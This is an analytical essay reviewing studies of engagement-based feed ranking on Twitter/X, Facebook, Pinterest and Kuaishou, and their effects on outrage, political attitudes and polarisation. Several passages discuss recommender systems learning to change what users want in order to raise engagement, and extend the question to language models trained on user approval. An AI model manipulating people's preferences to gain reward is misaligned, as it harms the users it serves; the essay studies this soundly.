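- Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, tried a system that values the whole future relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on 20% of the users of its short-video feed, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) found 0.131% more watch time and 0.021% better weekly retention.
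- Pinterest ranked images partly by whether users would come back to them. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

Pinterest has since tested a home feed trained on what users do later in their visits and afterwards (*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026). The companies started from different baselines, so their figures are only roughly comparable. All the figures measure use, which a system can increase by changing what people want, but also by finding better matches for existing tastes or introducing people to creators they like.

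### The noise objection

In 2021 zdgroff objected that noise would hide any gain from making people more predictable, and that serving existing tastes was much easier. Averaging over many users removes most of the noise, which weakens the first objection. For the user with a 0.5 chance of a click each day, the total over ten days varies by about 1.6 clicks either side of 5 through chance alone, which would hide a gain of 0.01 clicks. But a test with about 390,000 users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, and Pinterest's groups were 30 times larger. Kuaishou detected a retention gain of 0.021%.

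However, detecting that one ranker beats another is easier than learning which post changed someone. On a platform that shows a user 400 videos a day, a click on the tenth day could be partly due to any of several thousand earlier videos. Training has to find that connection while much simpler improvements are still available. zdgroff's point that most of the gain would come from serving existing tastes therefore still seems right to me, though no published test has separated that gain from the gain from changing tastes.

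### Are extreme users more predictable?

Few studies have directly tested Russell's claim that people with extreme views click more predictably, and the best available result goes against it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) measured how often people clicked on news that matched their political stance. Users in the centre did so at about twice the rate expected from random clicking, compared with about 1.5 times for users at the extremes.

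Extreme users did respond more. About 50% of those on the far left and 47% of those on the far right actively engaged, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found a similar pattern, with more engagement per view at both ends of the political range. *Decoding Political Polarization in Social Media Interactions* (2024) looked at how concentrated people's activity was, which is closer to predictability. In every political group, not only at the extremes, at least half of the users concentrated their comments on pages of a single leaning.

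The mechanism depends on whether a changed user clicks more, as in the ten-day example, not on whether the user becomes more predictable. Someone who ignores everything is perfectly predictable and earns the company nothing. Russell could therefore replace "more predictable" with "more responsive" and keep most of the argument. However, the surveys and logs compare different people rather than following the same people as they change. Partisans may comment more because argumentative people become partisans. If so, turning a quiet moderate into a partisan would gain the platform less than the comparison suggests.

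### A changed taste or a discovered one

A click log can't show whether a user's preferences changed or the user just learned something new, a distinction zdgroff drew. For example, a user who clicks on more gardening videos may have always liked gardening and only now found the channels.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how large an effect such a discovery can have. In 2022 a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users tried to get people to bed earlier. It recruited 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers to go to sleep, and between 1 and 5 a.m. it ranked these videos higher for a random 10% of users. Each user got at most one boosted video. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

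The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75% higher than in the comparison group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the boost ended. Over those eight weeks, games also took up 3.9% more of users' recommendations than they would have otherwise, while current affairs took up 1.3% less and books 2.4% less.

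The researchers think that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. One video produced the missing data, and the system adjusted. On this account, nobody's tastes changed and the system didn't plan anything. The explanation fits the shift towards related categories, although the experiment can't rule out that some users acquired a taste for late-night entertainment by watching more of it. A rise in engagement that outlasts its cause is therefore poor evidence that preferences changed. Under either explanation, a brief change to a feed altered behaviour for two months, contrary to what the people who made the change intended.

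A better test would show both groups the same unfamiliar posts afterwards. If a user clicks more only on the channels that the feed introduced, she has probably just learned about those channels. If she also clicks more on posts with the same slant from channels she doesn't know, it is more likely that what she wants has changed. Even then, she may have discovered a taste she already had, so researchers would also need to know what she liked beforehand.

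### Russell's mechanism and a simpler one

*Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* is a forum post recommending a video on that question. One commenter asked whether training would still select a model that showed as much extreme political content if such content did not make people's views any more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks. If so, the weak version of the argument already explains why the content is there, and Russell's mechanism adds nothing to the explanation.

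I think that is the more likely account of the feeds Russell was describing in 2019. His mechanism is sound in theory, and simulated recommenders do learn to change simulated users when they can and it increases their reward. Some companies now train systems with the incentive to do this. But no published test shows a real feed giving up clicks to change someone's politics, so his claim that this was already happening, and that fascism was one of the consequences, went well beyond the evidence.

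Whether ranking systems learn to change what people want could become a more pressing question as companies train them for longer horizons, and a related question arises for language models trained on user approval. A platform could test ranking systems by giving one group of users a ranker trained for a short horizon and another group one trained for a long horizon, then comparing how both groups respond to the same unfamiliar posts. Outsiders would struggle to do this. As *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out, experiments with real users are subject to platform policies and usually short, while simulations can run for as long as researchers like but depend on the researchers' assumptions about people.

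## What engagement ranking promotes, and how writers and politicians respond

The simpler mechanism, unlike Russell's, only requires that hostile posts get more responses than calm ones. Researchers can't tell from X's published weights whether its feed promotes hostile posts, but they can compare what a ranked feed shows people with what they would have seen in chronological order.

### Twitter's ranked feed against a chronological one

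Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison in February 2023 and reported it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter (now X) at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline, covering the page so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

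The chronological timeline is a useful baseline because it already reflects whom people choose to follow. Earlier studies found that angry tweets get more likes and retweets, but that could happen simply because people who enjoy anger follow angry accounts.

The table gives the main differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied in the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

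| What participants rated | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
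| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The difference in anger in political tweets stands out, and most of the others are small. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked timeline to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' contents. Its judgements showed a similar pattern, so the participants' political biases probably don't explain the result.

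The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users overall. They also had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally skip many. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that Twitter's ranking added anger and hostility beyond what people got from the accounts they followed.

### What people said they wanted

Participants slightly preferred the ranked timeline's tweets overall, but they preferred the chronological timeline's selection of political tweets. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. On politics, then, the ranking followed people's behavior rather than their stated preferences.

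Milli and colleagues next built a third timeline from the same tweets. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if not, and they kept the ten tweets with the highest scores. This timeline had less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The timeline also had fewer tweets from the other side than Twitter's did. How participants felt about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's.

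Asking people what they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant for them without making it any fairer to their opponents. But when the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, hostile content fell a great deal, and readers did not see more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter had already picked half of them for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets to choose from might find polite ones from the other side that readers would welcome.

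### How the people who share most shape the feed

A ranking can promote posts that most readers don't especially want if some users respond much more than others. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), build a model around this idea. Its users want to know some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and each starts with a private estimate. The estimates form a bell curve around the truth. Users click more readily on items near the top of the list, and most of them prefer items that lean their way. After clicking, a user may also "highlight" an item, meaning like or share it, if it is close to the user's own view. The further users are from the centre, the likelier they are to highlight things. In the simplest version, the probability that a user is the highlighting type is

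$$p(d) = 1 - e^{-d^2/2}$$

where $d$ is the user's distance from the centre in standard deviations. That gives 12% at half a standard deviation, 39% at one and 86% at two.

Each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and each highlight adds a further $\eta$, a weight that the platform sets. In the long run, an item's popularity is roughly proportional to $1+\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how readily users as a whole highlight it. Suppose a hypothetical moderate item has a $\mu$ of 0.05 and a partisan one has a $\mu$ of 0.15. If $\eta$ is 0, the two are equally popular. If $\eta$ is 10, the ratio of their popularity is about 1.5 to 2.5, and if $\eta$ is 100, it is about 6 to 16. However large $\eta$ is, the partisan item can't become more than about three times as popular, because users highlight it only three times as readily.

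As the weight $\eta$ rises, clicks move away from the truth and cluster on both sides of it. Engagement rises too, so a platform that cares mainly about engagement will choose a high weight. Germano and colleagues suggest taxing platforms for each highlight, which would make a lower weight more profitable.

The result depends on partisans sharing more than moderates do. If everyone were equally likely to share, a higher $\eta$ would move clicks closer to the truth, because most users start out near it. Germano and colleagues think this may be the case for restaurant reviews, or for the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people shared practical information before the subject became political. The same ranking rule could therefore help people on topics like these and mislead them on partisan ones such as immigration.

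Germano and Gómez later tested a similar model on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. The 1,534 American participants each saw lists of ten news articles. Each list covered one event and included outlets from across the political range. Participants clicked on one article per list and said whether they would like or share it, and their choices changed the order that later participants saw. In one condition, all participants had a common ranking based only on clicks. In the other, the left, centre and right had separate rankings, and a like or share counted 100 times as much as a click.

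Centrist articles rose to an average of 2.4th place under the shared ranking, but under the second ranking they fell to 3.9th for people on the left and 5.5th for people on the right. Articles from the furthest right rose from 7.7th place to 3.2nd for right-wing participants. Participants on both the left and the right clicked about 20% more on the most extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist articles. Participants in the centre did not significantly change what they clicked on.

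This happened without anyone writing a more extreme article. But the experiment changed personalisation and the reward for sharing at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed, though personalisation mattered more in the accompanying simulations. The participants also only said which articles they would like or share, and people may be more cautious when their friends can see what they like and share.

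### Writers learn what gets attention

In both the model and the experiment, the supply of articles is fixed. On a real platform, writers can see which posts do well and write more like them. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied this using 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and two experiments with a total of 240 people. They found that social learning increases expressions of outrage over time. They describe people learning through reinforcement, in which likes and shares reward them for expressing outrage, and through norms, in which they express outrage because those around them do.

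The British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, a summary of the research, adds that likes and shares had a particularly strong influence on people with politically moderate networks. This suggests that the loop can draw in people who were not already angry. Because the likes come from other people, this kind of learning would also happen on a chronological feed, but ranking can strengthen it by showing the angry post to more people who might like it. Molly Crockett, the senior researcher, pointed out that outrage plays a crucial part in social and political change, so an increase is not always harmful.

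Professional writers and advertisers respond to the same rewards more deliberately. For example, according to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, YouTube ranked videos by click-through before 2012, which filled the site with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. YouTube switched to ranking by watch time in response.

Facebook's 2018 change of formula affected news and politics more directly. Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted the company to help people have more meaningful social interactions, and Facebook presented the change as favouring friends and family over media and brands. The new score gave heavy weight to comments and reshares. It also included a prediction of how many likes, comments and further reshares a post would get if a user shared it with friends. According to internal Facebook documents quoted by Germano and colleagues, publishers could contribute to this score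 by posting things that people would reshare for their friends to respond to. The formula therefore rewarded articles that started conversations, including quarrels.

Narayanan writes that Facebook realised in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content. Posts that provoked outrage and division had gained reach. He thinks Facebook probably kept rewarding divisive posts even after it cut the weight on reshares in 2020, because it still gave comments a high weight. Fox News had long used divisive content to get attention, and he quotes a former social media producer who recalled deliberately posting content "that would be divisive and elicit a lot of comments".

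Politicians have similar reasons to change how they write. Narayanan says that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, citing research by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues on American politicians' tweets. Suppose a candidate's calm posts get 100 responses each and her attacks on opponents get 300. If two of every ten posts are attacks, she gets 1,400 responses, and if four are, she gets 1,800. But readers have limited attention, so if her rivals do the same, everyone may end up with the same share of it as before and twice as many attacks. A candidate who went back to two attacks would then get about a fifth less attention than her rivals, so each candidate has a reason to continue even if they all dislike the result.

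An audit like the one by Milli and colleagues would miss much of this change. For example, hostile posts might make up 10% of all posts before a platform introduces ranking, and 15% of people's feeds afterwards. Writers who notice might then post more hostile content, until it makes up 14% of posts and 20% of the ranked feed. An audit at that point would compare 20% with 14% and find a difference of 6 points, although the hostile share of the feed would have risen by 10 points. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that ranked feeds influence whom people follow, which also changes the chronological timeline.

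### Hostility without a ranked feed

These findings don't show that ranking created the demand for hostile content. When researchers in the Twitter audit ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted, participants were content to keep attacks on the other side. Later studies of YouTube, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had assumed that YouTube's recommendations led them there.

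Cable news and party competition also reward hostility. A channel can keep its viewers by making them angry at the other party, and a politician can raise money by attacking an opponent in a fundraising letter. If these incentives were making politicians less civil anyway, their tweets would have become less civil too. Politicians had an incentive to post more hostile tweets because those get more attention, but that doesn't show how much of the decline in civility the incentive caused.

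Narayanan reports that the top 1% of authors on Twitter receive 80% of tweet views. The figure covers all tweets, so it doesn't show who writes the hostile ones. But because views are so concentrated, a feed can look much angrier when a few prominent people change their tone, even if most users have not. A ranking formula may therefore have to influence only those few people to have a large effect on what everyone reads.

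These points reduce ranking's share of the blame, but they don't explain the Twitter result. Milli and colleagues compared two timelines for the same person at the same moment, so the politicians and news channels in the background were the same for both. The ranked timeline still had angrier tweets, and people wanted its political tweets less than those in the other timeline.

### From angrier posts to angrier people

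A change in what people read does not necessarily change what they believe. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites Milli and Germano for the claim that recommenders optimised for engagement "produce polarization as a byproduct of success". That claim goes further than the Twitter audit, in which Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about each side immediately after reading a tweet. They say it is unclear whether such effects last. The experiment with ranked news articles tracked what people clicked on, not whether their views changed.

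Germano and colleagues studied how political attitudes shifted around the time of Facebook's 2018 change. In Italy, they used 26,558 responses to Ipsos surveys from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who used the internet to form their political opinions with people who didn't. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the centre-left, centre and centre-right. Afterwards, the share among these internet users rose by 4.6 to 5.8 percentage points relative to the others, depending on the statistical controls. The gap was statistically significant from the third month. Affective polarisation also rose among these internet users, although Ipsos asked about it in fewer surveys. The researchers report shifts in the same direction in American data.

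The delay fits an effect that works through writers and habits, which would take time to build up. But Italy also held a general election in March 2018, about two months after Facebook's change. People who followed the campaign online may have reacted to it differently from people who followed it on television, even if Facebook hadn't changed its formula. The researchers allowed for different trends by age, education and other characteristics, and for events that affected a whole region, but those controls would not remove a difference between online and offline campaigning. The Italian survey also didn't ask who used Facebook, so the researchers couldn't compare Facebook users with other people who followed the campaign online.

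## What experiments on feeds show about political attitudes

Random assignment removes a weakness of the Italian survey, in which people had chosen whether to follow politics online. If chance decides who gets which feed, the groups differ at first only by luck, so a later difference too big to be luck must come from the feed. Researchers have now changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people in this way, or paid people to leave a platform.

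Many of these experiments measure warmth towards each party in degrees on a 100-point scale called a feeling thermometer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between Americans' ratings of their own party and the other has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, which gives a rough sense of scale for the results below.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

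During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments with consenting users. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block the results.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Over three months, the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

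A finding of "no significant change" does not rule out a small effect. The margin of error for affective polarisation was about 0.03 standard deviations either way. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by roughly 1.1 standard deviations over forty years, so the experiment could have missed an effect about as large as one year's average rise. The chronological feed also changed several things at once. It reduced incivility, which might calm people, and increased political content, which might agitate them. These effects could cancel out, leaving an average near zero.

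The blog post *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* suggests that users' activity may have kept falling because of a small feedback loop, in which people who logged in less also posted less, received fewer likes and comments, and so logged in even less.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory that Facebook makes people more extreme by surrounding them with their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 users, the researchers moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups further down the feed for some users and left the feed unchanged for the rest. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, these sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, against 53.7% in the control group. Surveys after the election, while the change was still in place, found no measurable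 effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

The intervention changed less of people's political reading than those figures suggest. For the median American user, political posts were only 6.9% of what Facebook showed, and 55% of political posts came from like-minded sources. Multiplying the two gives about 4 like-minded political posts in every 100, and cutting those by a third removes one or two. Posts from neutral sources filled most of the space, while posts from the other side increased only modestly. People also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw. Nyhan and colleagues demoted non-political posts too, because these can also signal which side a friend is on. Even so, the experiment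 made only a moderate change to whose posts people saw.

Extreme echo chambers were also less common than many critics had assumed. About a fifth of American Facebook users got more than 75% of their content from like-minded sources, so most users were not in an extreme echo chamber that an experiment could remove them from.

Other experiments in the Meta project removed reshares and political advertisements, and Stray and colleagues also count their effects on polarisation as null. In a Nature commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) wrote that the results showed the limits of changing feed algorithms to reduce polarisation.

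### Was Facebook's feed normal in 2020?

In a 2024 letter to *Science* (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*), Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its feed around the election, while the experiments were running. If those changes held back inflammatory or unreliable posts, Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with an unusually mild ranked one. Facebook's usual ranking might have produced a different result.

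Despite the objection, the study gives a fair estimate of the difference between the two feeds as they were then, because users were randomly assigned and both groups used Facebook in the same weeks. But the objection does limit what the study can show about Facebook's ranking in 2018 or 2022. For example, the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content may partly reflect how hard Meta was pushing such content down in the ranked feed at the time.

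This problem is less of a concern for Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both groups had a ranked feed and only the share of posts from like-minded sources differed. Still, if Meta's measures had removed the angriest posts from both groups' feeds, reducing that share could have had a smaller effect than it otherwise would.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

All the Meta experiments started with people who already had a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues also studied people who didn't. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological tab and an algorithmic one, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They recruited American users who were on X at least several times a month and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned tab for about seven weeks that summer. 4,965 people completed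 the study.

Of these participants, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments. About half of the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed switched to the ranked one, and about half of the nearly 3,800 who started on the ranked feed switched to the chronological one.

Switching the ranking on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The index combined policy priorities with views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. Switching the ranking off moved the index by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation.

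The raw percentages show the pattern more clearly than the index does.

| Share of participants who | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
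| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed and people who had left it both gave answers similar to those of people who had used it throughout. Only people who had used the chronological feed throughout answered differently. This is what one would expect if ranking changes opinions within weeks and the change persists after people leave the ranked feed.

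The evidence that switching ranking on has an effect is fairly good, but it comes from about 1,200 people, and several of the separate results only just reach statistical significance. The combined index is more convincing. If ranking had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1 time in 250. The evidence that switching ranking off has no effect is stronger, because that experiment had three times as many people. It would easily have detected a leftward shift of 0.12, and the reported figures rule out one of more than about 0.03.

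Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the chronological and ranked feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Ranking raised the share of posts by political activists from 21.5% to 27.3% and reduced the share from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. It raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1%, but the share of liberal posts only from 32.0% to 33.0%.

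The algorithm could have had this effect without anyone at X wanting a conservative feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which at that time was more conservative. In another country or year, the same system might push opinion the other way. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, among other things.

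Most of the shift was among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. If the difference is real, ranking may have increased ideological polarisation by moving Republicans and independents further from Democrats.

Whether a shift of this size matters depends partly on who uses the platform. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that only about 21% of American adults use X, but that journalists and politicians bring what happens there into newspapers and parliaments.

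### The accounts people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching the ranking on and off to the accounts people followed. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not more likely to follow liberal accounts. Switching the ranking off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

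Those choices carry over into the chronological feed. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that each post twice a day. The ranked feed shows her five activists who each post 20 times a day, and she follows them. When she goes back to the chronological feed, the activists write 100 of its 300 daily posts, though they are fewer than 5% of the accounts she follows.

The effect in the experiment was smaller but still substantial. Gauthier and colleagues checked what people who had switched to ranked feeds would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological, an increase of 60%.

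The Meta experiment by Guess and colleagues can't show that ranking never affected political attitudes, because it removed ranking from people who had used ranked feeds for years. If ranking had already influenced which Pages and groups those people followed, a chronological feed would still have shown them posts from those Pages and groups. The experiment does show that removing ranking for three months has little effect on political attitudes, which matters to anyone proposing that remedy.

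The followed-accounts explanation also has weaknesses. Gauthier and colleagues never switched the ranked feed on and then off again for the same people, so they infer persistence by comparing two different groups. The users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these users may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they read. Some had probably used the ranked feed before, since it was the default, so the experiment does not cleanly test the effect of first exposure to it.

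The explanation also gives less support to the claim that feeds make people hate each other. In the X experiment, switching on the ranking changed opinions about policy and current events but did not measurably change affective polarisation. The asymmetry is therefore a reason to doubt that the Meta experiments settled whether feeds affect political opinions, but the X experiment's result on hostility matches theirs, at least for seven weeks of exposure.

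### Changing only the hostile posts

X's own switch changes nearly everything about a feed at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to do harm. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

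The researchers ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 American users in total. Each lasted ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three as a baseline. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of the treated group. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own side. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party.

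People shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people shown more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes to three years or more of the long-term American trend in feelings towards the other party. In answers to questions placed in the feed, anger was about 5 points out of 100 lower with fewer hostile posts and about 5 points higher with more. The effects on emotions were not significant in the survey at the end.

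Each main result is only just statistically significant, but together they are more convincing because two separate experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the theory predicted. Participants were also unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since about three-quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

Participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which about 17 on average were hostile. The first experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 posts a day. The second raised it by 23%, or about 4 posts a day, yet feelings changed by at least as much. Hostile posts that agree with the reader may have an especially strong effect, or the similar results may be due to chance, since the margins of error are wide.

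Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but they did not find that hostile political posts got more than other political posts. The changes to the feed had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade a company to adopt such a ranking, but the experiment was too small to rule out losses a company would care about.

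### Five alternative rankings over six months

A week is a short time in which to judge a feed. Stray and colleagues ran a trial for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 American users. Their browser extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, but only on desktop computers. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and each of the other participants got one of five alternatives:

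- one moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- one did the same and also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on groups;
- one replaced political posts with posts that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats;
- one replaced political posts with posts that went against stereotypes of the parties;
- one added news from 95 credible outlets across the political range.

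Averaged over the five interventions, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, because people felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The largest reductions in polarisation came from adding news (0.044) and from promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage (0.042). Trust in other people in general also rose slightly, but the researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence.

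Stray and colleagues describe their effect of 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. This slightly overstates the similarity, because Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 degrees comes from people cooling towards their own. Stray and colleagues' trial was longer but had a smaller effect on warmth towards the other party.

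The statistical evidence is also modest. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and three of them changed significantly. If none of the ten had really changed, and they were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual significance threshold. The estimates showed lower polarisation under all five rankings, which supports the result, but less than five separate trials would, because all five were compared with the same control group. The added news also reduced polarisation without making people measurably better informed, which is puzzling.

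People with the alternative rankings spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X and 0.37 fewer on Facebook. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking can be better for society without necessarily making a company lose its users' attention. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly those who got the added news or the posts that challenged stereotypes.

Asking people to follow different sources is a simpler way to change what they read. Stray and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ro'ee Levy in which people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became slightly less polarised, by 0.96 degrees. But Christopher Bail and colleagues found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views could increase polarisation. Seeing more of the other side may therefore reduce or increase polarisation, perhaps depending on whether people see its newspapers or its most combative politicians.

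### Why some experiments find an effect and others don't

Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation on X, while Piccardi and colleagues found one. Both results can be right because the experiments changed different things. Gauthier and colleagues studied switching between X's ranked and chronological feeds. People who switch to the chronological feed still see the hostile posts of everyone they follow, and the audit by Milli and colleagues found only a small difference in hostility between the two feeds. Piccardi and colleagues instead removed nine-tenths of the posts they classed as hostile. Switching feeds also changed how much entertainment, news and activism people saw, and any of these changes could have offset the effect of a small increase in hostility.

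Timing may matter too. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their feelings after a week of changed feeds in an election summer, while Gauthier and colleagues asked after seven weeks in a quieter year. Participants may react to a change in tone at first and then get used to it, although the small effect in the six-month trial suggests that they don't get used to it entirely.

The platforms also differ in how much politics people see. Political posts made up about 7% of the median American's Facebook feed in 2020, 32% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X, and about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected there. These figures come from different classifiers, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who saw very little politics, but the difference is large. Rearranging a feed that is mostly family news and hobbies has little chance of changing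 political attitudes.

The results also disagree less than the words "effect" and "no effect" suggest. The Meta experiments could have missed a change in affective polarisation of up to about 0.03 standard deviations, and the switching-on experiment on X could have missed one of up to about 0.04. The average effect in the trial by Stray and colleagues was 0.027. An effect of that size could be present in all of these experiments and go undetected in most of them.

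These experiments only weakly support the third link in the argument about catastrophe. Feeds can change political attitudes, and hostile posts can make people colder towards the other side, but the direct effects over weeks or months are small. They would have to build up over years, or spread between people in ways that trials on separate individuals may miss, before they could destabilise a country. No experiment has shown that a platform's normal feed greatly increases affective polarisation.

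### Leaving social media altogether

Paying people to deactivate their accounts is a blunter test because it removes both the ranking and the accounts they follow. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for a month in 2018. Those who left knew less about the news, reported better wellbeing and scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on an index of political polarisation. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

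Gauthier and colleagues think this supports their account, because leaving a platform cuts people off from the activists they follow and switching off the ranking does not. But the index included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who stop using Facebook will more or less automatically see less of this news from their own side. Without that question, the effect on the index was half as large. The measures of affective polarisation did not change significantly.

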